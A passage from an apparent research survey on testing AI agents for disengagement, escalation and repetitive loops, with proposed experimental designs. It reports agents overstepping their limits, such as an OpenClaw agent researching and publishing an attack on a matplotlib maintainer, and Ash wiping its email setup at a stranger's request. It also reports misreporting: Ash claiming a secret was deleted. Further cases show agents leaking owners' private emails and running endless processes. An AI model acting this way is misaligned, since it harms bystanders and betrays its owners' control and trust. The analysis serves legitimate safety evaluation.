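Pausing a chat until the insults stop does little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old folder and some in the new one. Guey and colleagues tested chat replies without tools, so it is unclear whether these models would also abandon an agent task partway through.

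No model disengaged completely in the first three turns. Across all eight models, complete disengagement occurred in 4 of 384 conversations in the fourth turn and 62 in the fifth. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed almost all of these cases, whereas a single push revealed most of the concessions in the pushback experiments. But the abuse became more severe with every turn, so the results cannot separate the effect of its length from that of its severity. In a smaller comparison on the same tasks, models disengaged completely in 1 of 64 conversations with users who stayed frustrated without personal insults, and in 11 of 96 with users who became abusive. The wording differed in other ways too, and the researchers treat this difference as only suggestive.

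The models that withdrew could probably do the tasks, because the tasks were ordinary and the models differed mainly in how they responded to the abuse. But the tendency to withdraw may not be a fault. Gemini typically ended with "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", which reads like a reply to someone who has told it to go away. If a user's last message does amount to a dismissal, a model that leaves is following the user's instruction. Testers should therefore include a clear request in every abusive message.

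Guey and colleagues' labels do not record whether a model insulted the user back, but a definition in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) would cover this. It describes two ways a model can lose its composure with a hostile user. The model can collapse inward, for example by apologizing repeatedly, calling itself useless or giving up on the task, or it can turn hostile, for example with sarcasm, contempt or insults. Correcting the work calmly or setting a boundary counts as staying composed. It makes sense to report collapse and hostility separately, because an instruction to stand up to abusive users might reduce collapse while increasing hostility.

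Tests also need a realistic simulated user. Zeng and colleagues found that insults and threats build up over a session, while attempts to override the model's rules come mostly in the first message. For 20 of 23 models, users were more likely to be hostile immediately after the model apologised. Models apologise after mistakes, which annoy people, so this does not show that apologies provoke hostility. Models that apologised more often also received less hostility overall. A simulated user who gets angry at the agent's actual errors will be more realistic than one who sends insults on a fixed schedule.

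A model can give a rude user a worse answer without any hostility, so the effect of rudeness on accuracy is not a measure of escalation. The findings on accuracy also conflict. *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) reports research in which rudeness made models less likely to fix users' problems, while *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports a study in which the rudest prompts seemed to produce the most accurate answers.

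### A rejected contribution and a public attack

The best-documented case of an agent retaliating against a person began with a polite refusal. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up part of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the request, explaining that the issue was intended for human contributors.

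The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. According to Shambaugh's first account, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the post accused him of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened and insecure. It used personal information from the web and presented invented details as facts. In a comment on the closed request, the agent linked to the post and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

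The agent also published a log of its work, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), in which it listed the closed request as an "obstacle" and described searching Shambaugh's past contributions. It found an accepted change of his with a 25% speed-up and presented this as hypocrisy, because its own change offered 36%. The next heading in the log is "Counterattack". The agent listed as a lesson that research is "weaponizable", and its planned next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". The attack therefore took several steps, and at each one the agent could have chosen something milder.

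The refusal had ordinary reasons, which Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib required a human who understood each contribution. The maintainers had also set this issue aside so that new programmers could learn on it, and Shambaugh had spent more time writing it up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. The agent could not have known about that later decision, but Shambaugh had told it in a comment that the issue was for humans. It could have asked for an exception, offered its measurements to a human contributor or moved on to another project.

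The attack swayed some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

### How much a human contributed

Whether this was escalation by an agent depends on what its operator did. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that a person could easily prompt one to. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also cast doubt on agents' autonomy, because much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents, had clearly come from humans.

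In his post on the forensics, Shambaugh reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that the agent itself chose to retaliate, since an operator could have sent it an instruction at any time.

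The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They say they supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and told it to "act more professional" only after people had reacted badly. The statement is ambiguous about whether the operator dictated the agent's responses. It includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. Nobody has published logs that would confirm the account.

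Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the attack. The apology and the lack of further attacks are evidence against a deliberate troll, but the operator waited six days to come forward and remained anonymous, which makes the operator's account harder to trust.

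The operator also released the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md and which the agent can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, to "call things out", not to "stand down" if it was right, and not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The operator may have written it, or the agent may have added it while rewriting the file. Shambaugh thinks a mixture of the two is most likely.

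The agent had everything it needed for a milder response, so a missing tool can't explain this case. It's also not clear that the agent was unable to judge what response was proportionate. A tester could check this, as with the refund agent, by asking the same model what another agent in this position should do.

The remaining explanations are the assigned persona and the model's own propensity. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that OpenClaw inserts the personality file into the model's context on every turn. If the attacks stopped when the tester replaced the combative file with a plain one, this would be a harness failure by the definitions used here. If they continued, the model's propensity would be the better explanation. The operator used several models from different companies, and the published record does not show which one wrote the attack. The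 case therefore shows that a deployed agent can produce such an attack, but not that any particular model tends to retaliate.

To separate the persona's effect from the model's own propensity, the tester could replay the rejection with each candidate model and three personality files: the published one, OpenClaw's default and an empty one. The tester should simulate the blog and the code site so that no real person gets hurt. The tester should also run a version in which the maintainer rejects the code on technical grounds. If the agent attacks only when the refusal mentions that it is an AI, it is responding to being rejected as an AI rather than to rejection in general. The personality file should be read-only in every run, since the agent could otherwise rewrite it.

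### Persistent strangers and an agent's email

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues also studied OpenClaw agents under pressure, in a laboratory where they could read the logs. (They are a different team from the Shapira and colleagues who analysed preference training.) For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where other people could also talk to it. The agents could run any command and edit their own instructions. The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says its agents are not meant for several users.

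The researchers looked for failures and reported the ones they found, so their cases show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often. They acknowledge this and compare their method to penetration testing, where one successful break-in is enough to prove a weakness.

In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent they did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and suggested partial solutions, but the researcher kept pressing. Ash eventually described resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. It asked for confirmation, the researcher approved twice, and Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine.

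The reset did not protect the secret. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The owner also had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

The missing deletion tool was a problem with the setup and led Ash to look for other methods. Ash's mistaken belief that a local reset would delete the provider's copy was perhaps a capability failure. Ash also misjudged how drastic a response was needed, since, as the researchers point out, it could have asked the other person to change the password. It did recognise that the reset was extreme and asked for permission, but it asked the stranger instead of its owner.

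A deletion tool would probably have prevented the reset, but by itself it would have let a stranger delete emails from the owner's account. A tester should therefore vary both whether Ash has the tool and who is asking. If Ash deletes the email for a stranger as readily as for its owner, its failure to check authority needs fixing with or without the tool. If Ash refuses the stranger once its instructions specify who may approve changes, the original setup left out information it needed.

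### Blame, urgency and the missing baseline

The second case involved guilt. Another researcher, also not the owner, had sent Ash an email whose text was lost through a technical error. Ash suggested several ways to recover it, but the researcher rejected them all and accused Ash of violating privacy. Ash apologised. The researcher then said time was running out and asked for a table of all recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and after another request sent the full text of nine unrelated emails.

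The sequence suggests that blame and urgency led the agent to give in, but the study has no matching conversation in which someone made the same request politely. Its other cases suggest that a polite request might have worked just as well. Two other agents ran commands, transferred data and disclosed files for a stranger who gave no clear reason and applied no comparable pressure. Another agent, Jarvis, listed its owner's emails for a stranger who mentioned a deadline but did not blame it for anything. If an agent helps almost anyone, guilt can't increase its compliance much, so a test is unlikely to detect an effect.

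The agents refused some requests, including requests for their configuration files. One agent, Doug, became suspicious when a stranger tried to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. Jarvis refused a direct request for its owner's social security number, then forwarded the full email containing it. The agents seem to have refused when a request looked harmful and complied when the same harm was less visible. That is a weakness in recognising risk, and the refusals don't show that the agents can withstand emotional pressure.

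To measure the effect of guilt, a tester could give the agent an owner-only rule and three versions of the email request: a plain one, one that falsely accuses the agent of a privacy breach, and one that accurately describes a mistake it made. In the accurate version, apologizing and offering to repair the damage may be the right response, but sending a stranger other people's emails would be wrong in all three. If the agent also breaks the rule for the plain request, the tester should fix that first, because guilt then explains little of the failure.

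These agents rarely acted on their own and usually went back to a human for detailed instructions, even when the owner had told them to be autonomous. In the matplotlib case, the operator of MJ Rathbun had told it to set up its own scheduled tasks and not to ask before responding. This difference fits the view that the operator's configuration contributed to the attack, though the two settings differed in many other ways, including the models.

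### Escalation without an opponent

An agent can escalate even when nobody is hostile. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business over many days. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed a delivery had already arrived. When it could not find the goods, it decided the business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee, which the agent reported to the FBI as a financial crime. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent increasingly extreme legal threats.

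Both runs began with a factual mistake, which points to a capability failure. But a mistaken belief about a delivery does not by itself explain a letter to the FBI, so the escalation needs its own test. A tester could rewind such a run to just after the mistake and tell the agent when the goods will arrive. If it apologises and carries on, the false belief was driving the escalation. The tester could also set up a separate run in which the supplier really has kept the money. If the agent threatens total legal destruction over a small order even when it has the facts right, it is prone to disproportionate responses. These were older models, and the runs are useful mainly for showing how escalation can follow a factual mistake.

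Crisis simulations test escalation at higher stakes, but they are also role-play. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of countries, and all five escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In simulated nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne published in 2026, three newer models played against each other and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Fiction and strategy games about nuclear crises usually involve escalation, so the models may partly have been reproducing what usually happens in such stories, much as ChatGPT reproduced what usually happens in a parking dispute. The neutral opening in the 2024 work is a useful control because it removes the initial provocation, but the war-game setting remains. The results are most relevant to using a model as an adviser in a similar exercise, and are much weaker evidence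 of how a support agent will treat an angry customer.

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported agents that had kept going when something blocked them, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some of its cases.

### Separating the insult from the obstacle

Hostility and obstacles often arrive together in real use, but the main studies each examine only one of them. Guey and colleagues insulted models whose task was not blocked. The matplotlib agent met a refusal without insults. A tester can cross the two, here for an agent that submits code to a project:

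| | Courteous maintainer | Insulting maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the code | Neutral baseline | Effect of the insult alone |
| Rejects the code | Effect of the obstacle alone | Effect of both together |

The rejection should give the same reason with or without the insult, and the insult should be the same with or without the rejection. If the agent attacks the maintainer only when an insult and a rejection come together, testing either one alone would miss the problem. If it attacks after any rejection, training it to stay calm when insulted may not address the cause.

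The test must also give the agent a reasonable way out, such as asking another maintainer to review the decision or reporting the problem to its owner. Without one, a drastic action may only show that the agent lacked a better tool, as with Ash and the missing delete function. The tester should note when the agent first had a milder option and whether it mentioned that option before rejecting it.

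An evaluation should count each step of an escalation separately rather than score only the worst outcome. An agent may write a sarcastic reply, search for personal details about the maintainer, draft an attack and then publish it. An agent that often drafts attacks but rarely publishes them could cause a serious incident if a single instruction changed. The score should also separate actions the owner can undo from those the owner cannot. The owner can delete a rude draft, but other people may copy a public post before anyone takes it down.

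Serious escalation is probably rare in most agents, so a few calm runs are weak evidence that an agent won't escalate. By the formula given earlier, a tester needs 299 runs without an attack to rule out a true attack rate above 1% with 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an agent that handles 500 rejected requests a month would still attack about five people a month.

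## Repetition: when an agent keeps doing what has failed

An agent that meets an obstacle may repeat the same failed action until it runs out of steps, rather than escalate. This perseveration rarely hurts anyone directly, but it uses up steps the agent could have used to solve the problem or ask for help. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that runs containing a loop failed more often than other runs in all six models it compared. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs failed, against 12% of the others. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so looping itself accounts for only part of this gap.

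### Four kinds of loop and how to detect them

| What repeats | Example | Detection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text within one reply | A model restates the same fact about a maths problem until it hits the output limit | The same run of 30 words or word fragments appears at least 20 times |
| A tool call | An agent searches for the same file with the same arguments | The call and its result both match an earlier step; as an alarm during a run, the same call three or more times running |
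| A plan in new words | An agent rewrites the same line of code in slightly different ways, and the same test keeps failing | Near-identical reasoning before successive attempts, or a recurring sequence of three or more actions, without progress |
| A conversation between agents | Two agents keep answering each other's questions | A fixed number of turns in which neither agent finishes part of the task or learns anything from outside |

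The rule for text comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) by Pipis, Garg and colleagues, who lowered the threshold to 10 repeats for models that write shorter answers. The rule that compares a call and its result with earlier steps comes from Chen and colleagues. They ignore differences in spacing and argument order, and they do not count a repeated call that returns something new. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, is stricter and flags an agent only after the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

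A loop rate means little unless it is reported with the rule used to detect loops, because that rule can decide whether a run counts as having a loop. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, an agent had to count groups of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, did some other work, then ran the identical search twice more. Each search returned the same server because the agent had not marked it as visited. This run has two repeats under the matching rule, but none under a rule that requires three identical calls in a row.

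Exact matching also misses loops. An error message that contains the time looks new on every attempt, so the tester should strip out times and request numbers before comparing results. A check for consecutive identical calls can miss a cycle of different actions. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, therefore look for any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a run, such as A, B, C and later A, B, C again.

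Repetition is hardest to detect automatically when the agent restates a failed plan in new words. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that made a mistake in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, restarted its analysis and made the same mistake several more times. A program can measure how similar the passages of reasoning are, but a person should check a sample of its results, because two sensible attempts at the same problem also share much of their wording.

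When agents appear to be stuck in a loop with each other, a person may be prompting them. In the *Agents of Chaos* laboratory, two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their alarmed owner shut one down. Shapira and colleagues then found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Testers should record loops separately from the verdict on safety or success. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports government institutes' tests of whether two agents would commit fraud or leak private information. If a technical failure made it impossible to judge an agent's safety, the annotators marked the run "NA". On ordinary tasks with a hidden risk, a run counted as a fail if the agent was technically unable to finish. The pass rate divides passes by all tasks, so either label lowers it. An agent that got stuck would therefore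 look less safe even if it had done nothing harmful.

### What a recorded failure does to a small model

Once a failed call and its error message are in the context, the model should be less likely to write that call again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this with six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in most commercial agents.

The main experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan took the correct call at some point in a task and broke it in a fixed way, for example by changing the argument "name" to "contact_name". All the models thus faced mistakes from the same pool. Gumaan then compared how probable each model found the broken call before and after the context showed it failing. The difference is the corrective gain:

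$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}).$$

Here $C$ is the context before the attempt, $a$ is the broken call, $o_{\text{fail}}$ is the error message, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes $a$ next. A positive gain means that the record of the failed attempt makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as it should, and a negative gain means that it makes the model more likely to do so.

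The record does two things at once: it puts the wording of the call in front of the model, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan used a third context in which the same call receives a neutral reply, $o_{\text{neutral}}$, that reports neither success nor failure. Adding and subtracting the log-probability in that context splits the gain into two terms:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{meaning}}$$

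If error messages worked as intended, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term. For the smallest model, copying was 21.69 and meaning was +2.23, so the gain was −23.92. The average gain across the six models was −17.38, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. Each word fragment of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its wording with the failed one, but its increase was only 4.30, compared with 17.38 for the failed call.

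Gumaan also compared four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. This share doesn't measure how often an agent would repeat itself in use, because a model can write many things besides those four calls. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word fragment, gives a more direct measure. Under it, the average rate at which models reproduced the failed call exactly rose from 0% to 19%. The results split by model family, with the three SmolLM2 models repeating the call in 27% to 43% of cases and the other three in 0% to 3%.

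In the two models Gumaan used to test error messages, shortening the message, lengthening it with a hint, or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability of repetition about the same. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made repetition more likely, and so did a second identical failure. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect across all six models. In the two-model test, "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as a full description, which supports the view that the call's wording causes most of the effect.

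An inability to read errors does not fully explain the repetition. When three of the models repaired Python programs, seeing real error output made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but their tendency to copy it was stronger than this effect by a median factor of about 61.

### Why deleting the failure also fails

If the wording of the failed call causes the repetition, deleting the whole attempt seems likely to stop it. Gumaan tested this and several alternatives by letting one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task.

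| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Shows everything but blocks the failed call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
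| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most repetition. It returns the model to the context in which it made the mistake, and with greedy decoding the same context always produces the same output. The 80% repetition rate is close to the maximum that the step limit allows. If one call succeeds and the next five are identical failures, four of those five are repeats.

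This is compatible with the first experiment, in which no model wrote the broken call until it appeared in the context. Gumaan constructed the broken calls in that experiment, whereas in a free run the failed call is the one the model prefers in that context, so removing the record brings the preference back. To prevent a repeat, the context after a failure therefore has to differ from the context before it, without quoting the failed call. Deletion should do less damage when the model samples its words at random, since a second attempt can then come out differently.

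None of the changes that reduced copying helped the agent solve more tasks. About 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences where the task needed a tool call, and rearranging the context doesn't fix that. When the harness blocked one failed call, the agent kept the call and attached pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise success, from 10 tasks to 14, although the fall in repetition was within the range of chance. (One passage of the paper says that the instruction increased repetition and that the description raised success, but its results table shows neither.)

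### Evidence from larger models

Within each model family, Gumaan's larger models copied less. This trend is of little use for predicting the size at which the effect would vanish, because the estimate ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters depending on which model is left out.

Larger models do loop. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash often repeated an identical call immediately after the first one failed or returned nothing. When the agent planned one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. When it planned all its calls in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. The model can evidently write a plan without duplicates. But an agent that plans everything in advance rarely has to react to a failure, so the lower rates do not show that the model would react well to one.

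Chen and colleagues studied repetition in CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks with many tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it saw its full history and 57.3% when the harness replaced older steps with a summary. With summaries, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B looped in 42.9% and 38.5% of runs. With the full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models, but its rate nearly tripled with summaries.

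To find out why summaries matter, the researchers removed the record of the most recent call from the context at 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs. The model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and 3.3% with it, so here the record reduced repetition, as harness designers hope.

A further test suggests that copying matters less in this model. At 150 points where the model had looped, the researchers varied how the context recorded the earlier call:

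| What the context contains | Repeats the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line stating the call and result | 17.6% |
| The result, without saying that the agent made the call | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

The original wording produced the fewest repeats, but it should have produced the most if copying dominated. These experiments used completed calls and did not single out failed ones, so they don't show how a large model reacts to an error. Running Gumaan's three contexts on a larger model would show this and take only a few hundred calculations per model.

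### Errors in learning

Pipis and colleagues trace loops to what a model failed to learn in training. They gave nine open-weight reasoning models competition maths problems and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable word. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), all nine looped on some problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that had generated its training examples looped in 4%. The small model looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

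One of their two mechanisms is a kind of risk aversion. Suppose the right next step depends on the details of the problem, and the model cannot tell which of $n$ possible steps is right. In the training examples, the right step follows with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, such as going back to the start, with probability $p$. A model that cannot tell the $n$ steps apart learns to give each of them a probability of

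$$\frac{1-p}{n},$$

while the easy step keeps its probability $p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each possible step forward gets 0.14 and going back gets 0.30. A model that always takes the most probable option goes back, faces the same choice and goes back again, even though its training examples moved forward 70% of the time.

The other mechanism can occur even when no step is hard. If five options are equally good, a trained model may slightly prefer one, and it tends to prefer the same one when it faces that choice again. In an artificial path-finding task, a model with this bias reached the goal in 44% of greedy attempts and in about 99% of attempts when the researchers added randomness. The researchers later retrained the models affected by a reported technical fault in the artificial experiments, and the main conclusions held.

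Randomness helps the risk-averse model much less. At temperature 1, its paths in the same kind of task were still 2.7 times as long as those of a model that had learned perfectly. Raising the temperature can therefore also help diagnose why a model loops. If the loops disappear and the answers become short and correct, the model probably had only a slight bias. If the answers stay long and are often wrong, it probably doesn't know the next step.

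Loops also reinforce themselves, because each time a model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to produce that phrase again. Something similar seems to happen with actions. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that agents' actions became steadily more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before a loop began. A tester who looks only at the first repeated call may therefore miss an earlier cause.

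The account fits agents well, though Pipis and colleagues studied text rather than tool calls. When an agent can't find a file, searching again is easier than working out why the file is missing. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, shows the same relation between ability and repetition. Qwen3-VL-8B made an average of 16.55 tool calls per task and got 23.4% of tasks right, while GPT-5 made 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right.

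### Earlier failures as contamination

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, blames the failed attempts that remain in the context. (This is not the Yang who led the pushback experiments.) The model assumes a task of $T$ steps, with an error rate of $\varepsilon_0$ per step on the first attempt and a higher rate $\varepsilon_1$ on every later one. An attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ the first time and $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$ afterwards, so the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

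$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang applied this to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent should have solved 98.6% within three. The observed 81.2% implies that each retry after a failure had a success rate, $p_1$, of 11.3%. If each task took eight steps, the error rate per step would rise from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, about sevenfold.

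Yang reports that the model fits the data with almost no error, but this is weak support. The value of $p_1$ comes from the same 81.2% that the model then reproduces, so the fit could not have failed. An explanation without contamination fits just as well. If the agent always solved 69.3% of the tasks, had a 50% chance of solving another 13.6% on each attempt, and never solved the remaining 17.1%, it would also solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

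Yang's comparison data favour this explanation. Two other agents started afresh for each attempt, so earlier failures could not affect later ones. They fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts, by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes those gaps to some tasks being harder than others, but that could also explain the first agent's gap.

Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry. This assumes a fresh attempt has an independent chance of success, which Gumaan's greedy agent did not have. To measure contamination, a tester could take tasks an agent has just failed and retry each one many times at the same temperature, half with the failed attempt in the context and half without it. Because both halves contain the same tasks, any difference in success rate would come from the context.

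### Missing stop conditions

Some agents repeat an action because their instructions don't specify when to stop. Shapira and colleagues asked one of their agents to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering the same emails because the instruction didn't exclude those it had already answered. They first asked it to keep track of its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

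The researchers also tried to cause loops. When one of them asked Ash, the agent from the email cases, to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources, but it left the programs running.

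In the last attempt, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The agents did so for about an hour, designed a procedure for working together, and then ended the exchange themselves.

The relay was wasteful, but it wasn't clearly perseveration. The agents were doing what the researcher had asked, and they had no sign that it wasn't working. The background programs are a better example of a failure, because Ash could describe the problem but did nothing about it.

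Stop conditions can also be missing from the harness's code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) used an automatic scanner to look for endless loops in 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 possible cases. Most involved unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one, the program asked a model for a plan until it received one it could parse, so the loop would never end if the model kept making the same formatting error. The low number suggests that most projects have some limit, though a scanner finds only the patterns it looks for.

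### When worse information helps

Zenkri and Brock found that an agent can get stuck less often when its observations are wrong. They used a lockbox puzzle with four moving parts, each with two positions. Hidden locks determine which parts can move, and the agent has 20 moves to free a target part. When OpenAI's o1 controlled a real robot arm, it solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with either ordinary camera images or an exact description of the positions. It reached that rate after 11 moves with the images and 15 with the description, although it misread the images far more often.

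The researchers then simulated the lockbox with GPT-4o and told the agent the opposite of what had happened for a set share of its moves. Its success rate rose from 23.3% with accurate reports to roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of reports were reversed. Action loops were also least common at 40%, and success fell again when more than 40% were reversed.

A likely explanation is that a failed move leaves the lockbox unchanged, so an accurate report gives the agent nearly the same context as before and it makes the same choice, while a false report changes the context. This fits Gumaan's finding that an agent needs a different context after a failure. But the evidence is correlational, because the false reports changed success and loops together, and nobody reduced the loops alone to see whether success would improve.

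The improvement is not evidence of better reasoning. If a part is equally likely to move or stay, an accurate report carries one bit of information, and a report that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. The agent did best when the reports gave it almost no information, so it may have solved the puzzle mostly by trying more combinations. Running an agent that moves parts at random would show how much of the success this explains. The researchers also tested only old models on one puzzle, so the result is a reason to check current agents for such loops, but not evidence that they have them.

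### Finding the cause of a loop

To find out why an agent loops, a tester can save the run just before a repeated action, change one thing, and rerun the agent from that point about 20 times.

| Change at the saved point | What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a record that a summary had dropped | The agent moves on | Harness failure |
| Describe the failure instead of quoting the call | The agent takes a useful new step | Harness failure |
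| Describe the failure instead of quoting the call | The agent makes new mistakes | Capability failure, with a harness that made it repetitive |
| Add a rule for when the task is finished | The agent stops correctly | Harness failure, through incomplete instructions |
| Show the log to the same model in a new conversation | It names a workable next step that it does not take in the run | Propensity failure |
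| Let the model reason for longer, then let a stronger model take over | Only the stronger model makes progress | Capability failure |

Pipis and colleagues used the last of these tests on one maths problem. They stopped the small model just before its final loop and let the larger model continue from the same text. The larger model made substantial progress without looping, so the text contained enough information to continue solving the problem.

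The loops in Gumaan's smallest agents are mostly capability failures that the harness makes worse. Better presentation stops much of the repetition, but the agent still can't do the task. Summarising the history caused Qwen3-8B's rise from 29.0% to 57.3%, so that rise is a harness failure. The initial 29.0% needs another explanation, because those runs kept the full history.

Chen and colleagues trained each model to prefer an action it had taken later in the same run over the one it had repeated, without showing it any correct answers. With summaries, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. It mostly could not find a better step, and often ended the task at points where it used to loop. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the same kind of training. The training taught it no new solutions, so some of its loops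 had been propensity failures.

### When trying again is right

Repetition is often correct. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished should send the same call each time. *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, notes that an agent may call one tool repeatedly to fetch the next page of results or look up several people. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model still repeated some calls, but 69.8% of those repeats returned new information, compared with 29.9% before training.

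Whether to retry after an error depends on how likely the cause is to go away. Suppose a share $h$ of such errors is temporary, and a retry succeeds with probability $s$ when the error is temporary. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$s \cdot \frac{h(1-s)^k}{h(1-s)^k + 1 - h}.$$

If a server reports that it is busy, $h$ might be 0.8 and $s$ might be 0.5. The first retry then has a 40% chance of success, the fourth 17% and the sixth 6%. If a file is missing, $h$ might be 0.02, and even the first retry has only a 1% chance. A single retry limit for all errors will therefore be too low for some and too high for others. A tester should not count the first few retries of a busy server as perseveration.

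Retrying is riskier when the action changes something. A refund call may time out after the money has left the account, and a second call would then pay the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a harness that checks whether the action took effect and, if it did not, retries once.

A new approach is not always better than a repeated one. If an agent lacks permission to delete a folder, sending the same command five times does no harm, but trying five different ways around the restriction could be escalation. Gumaan similarly argues that an agent that keeps finding new things to try after several failures may do more damage than one that is stuck. A test that rewards an agent for breaking out of loops should therefore also check what the agent does next, and count stopping to ask for help as a success.

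## What agent benchmarks measure and what they miss

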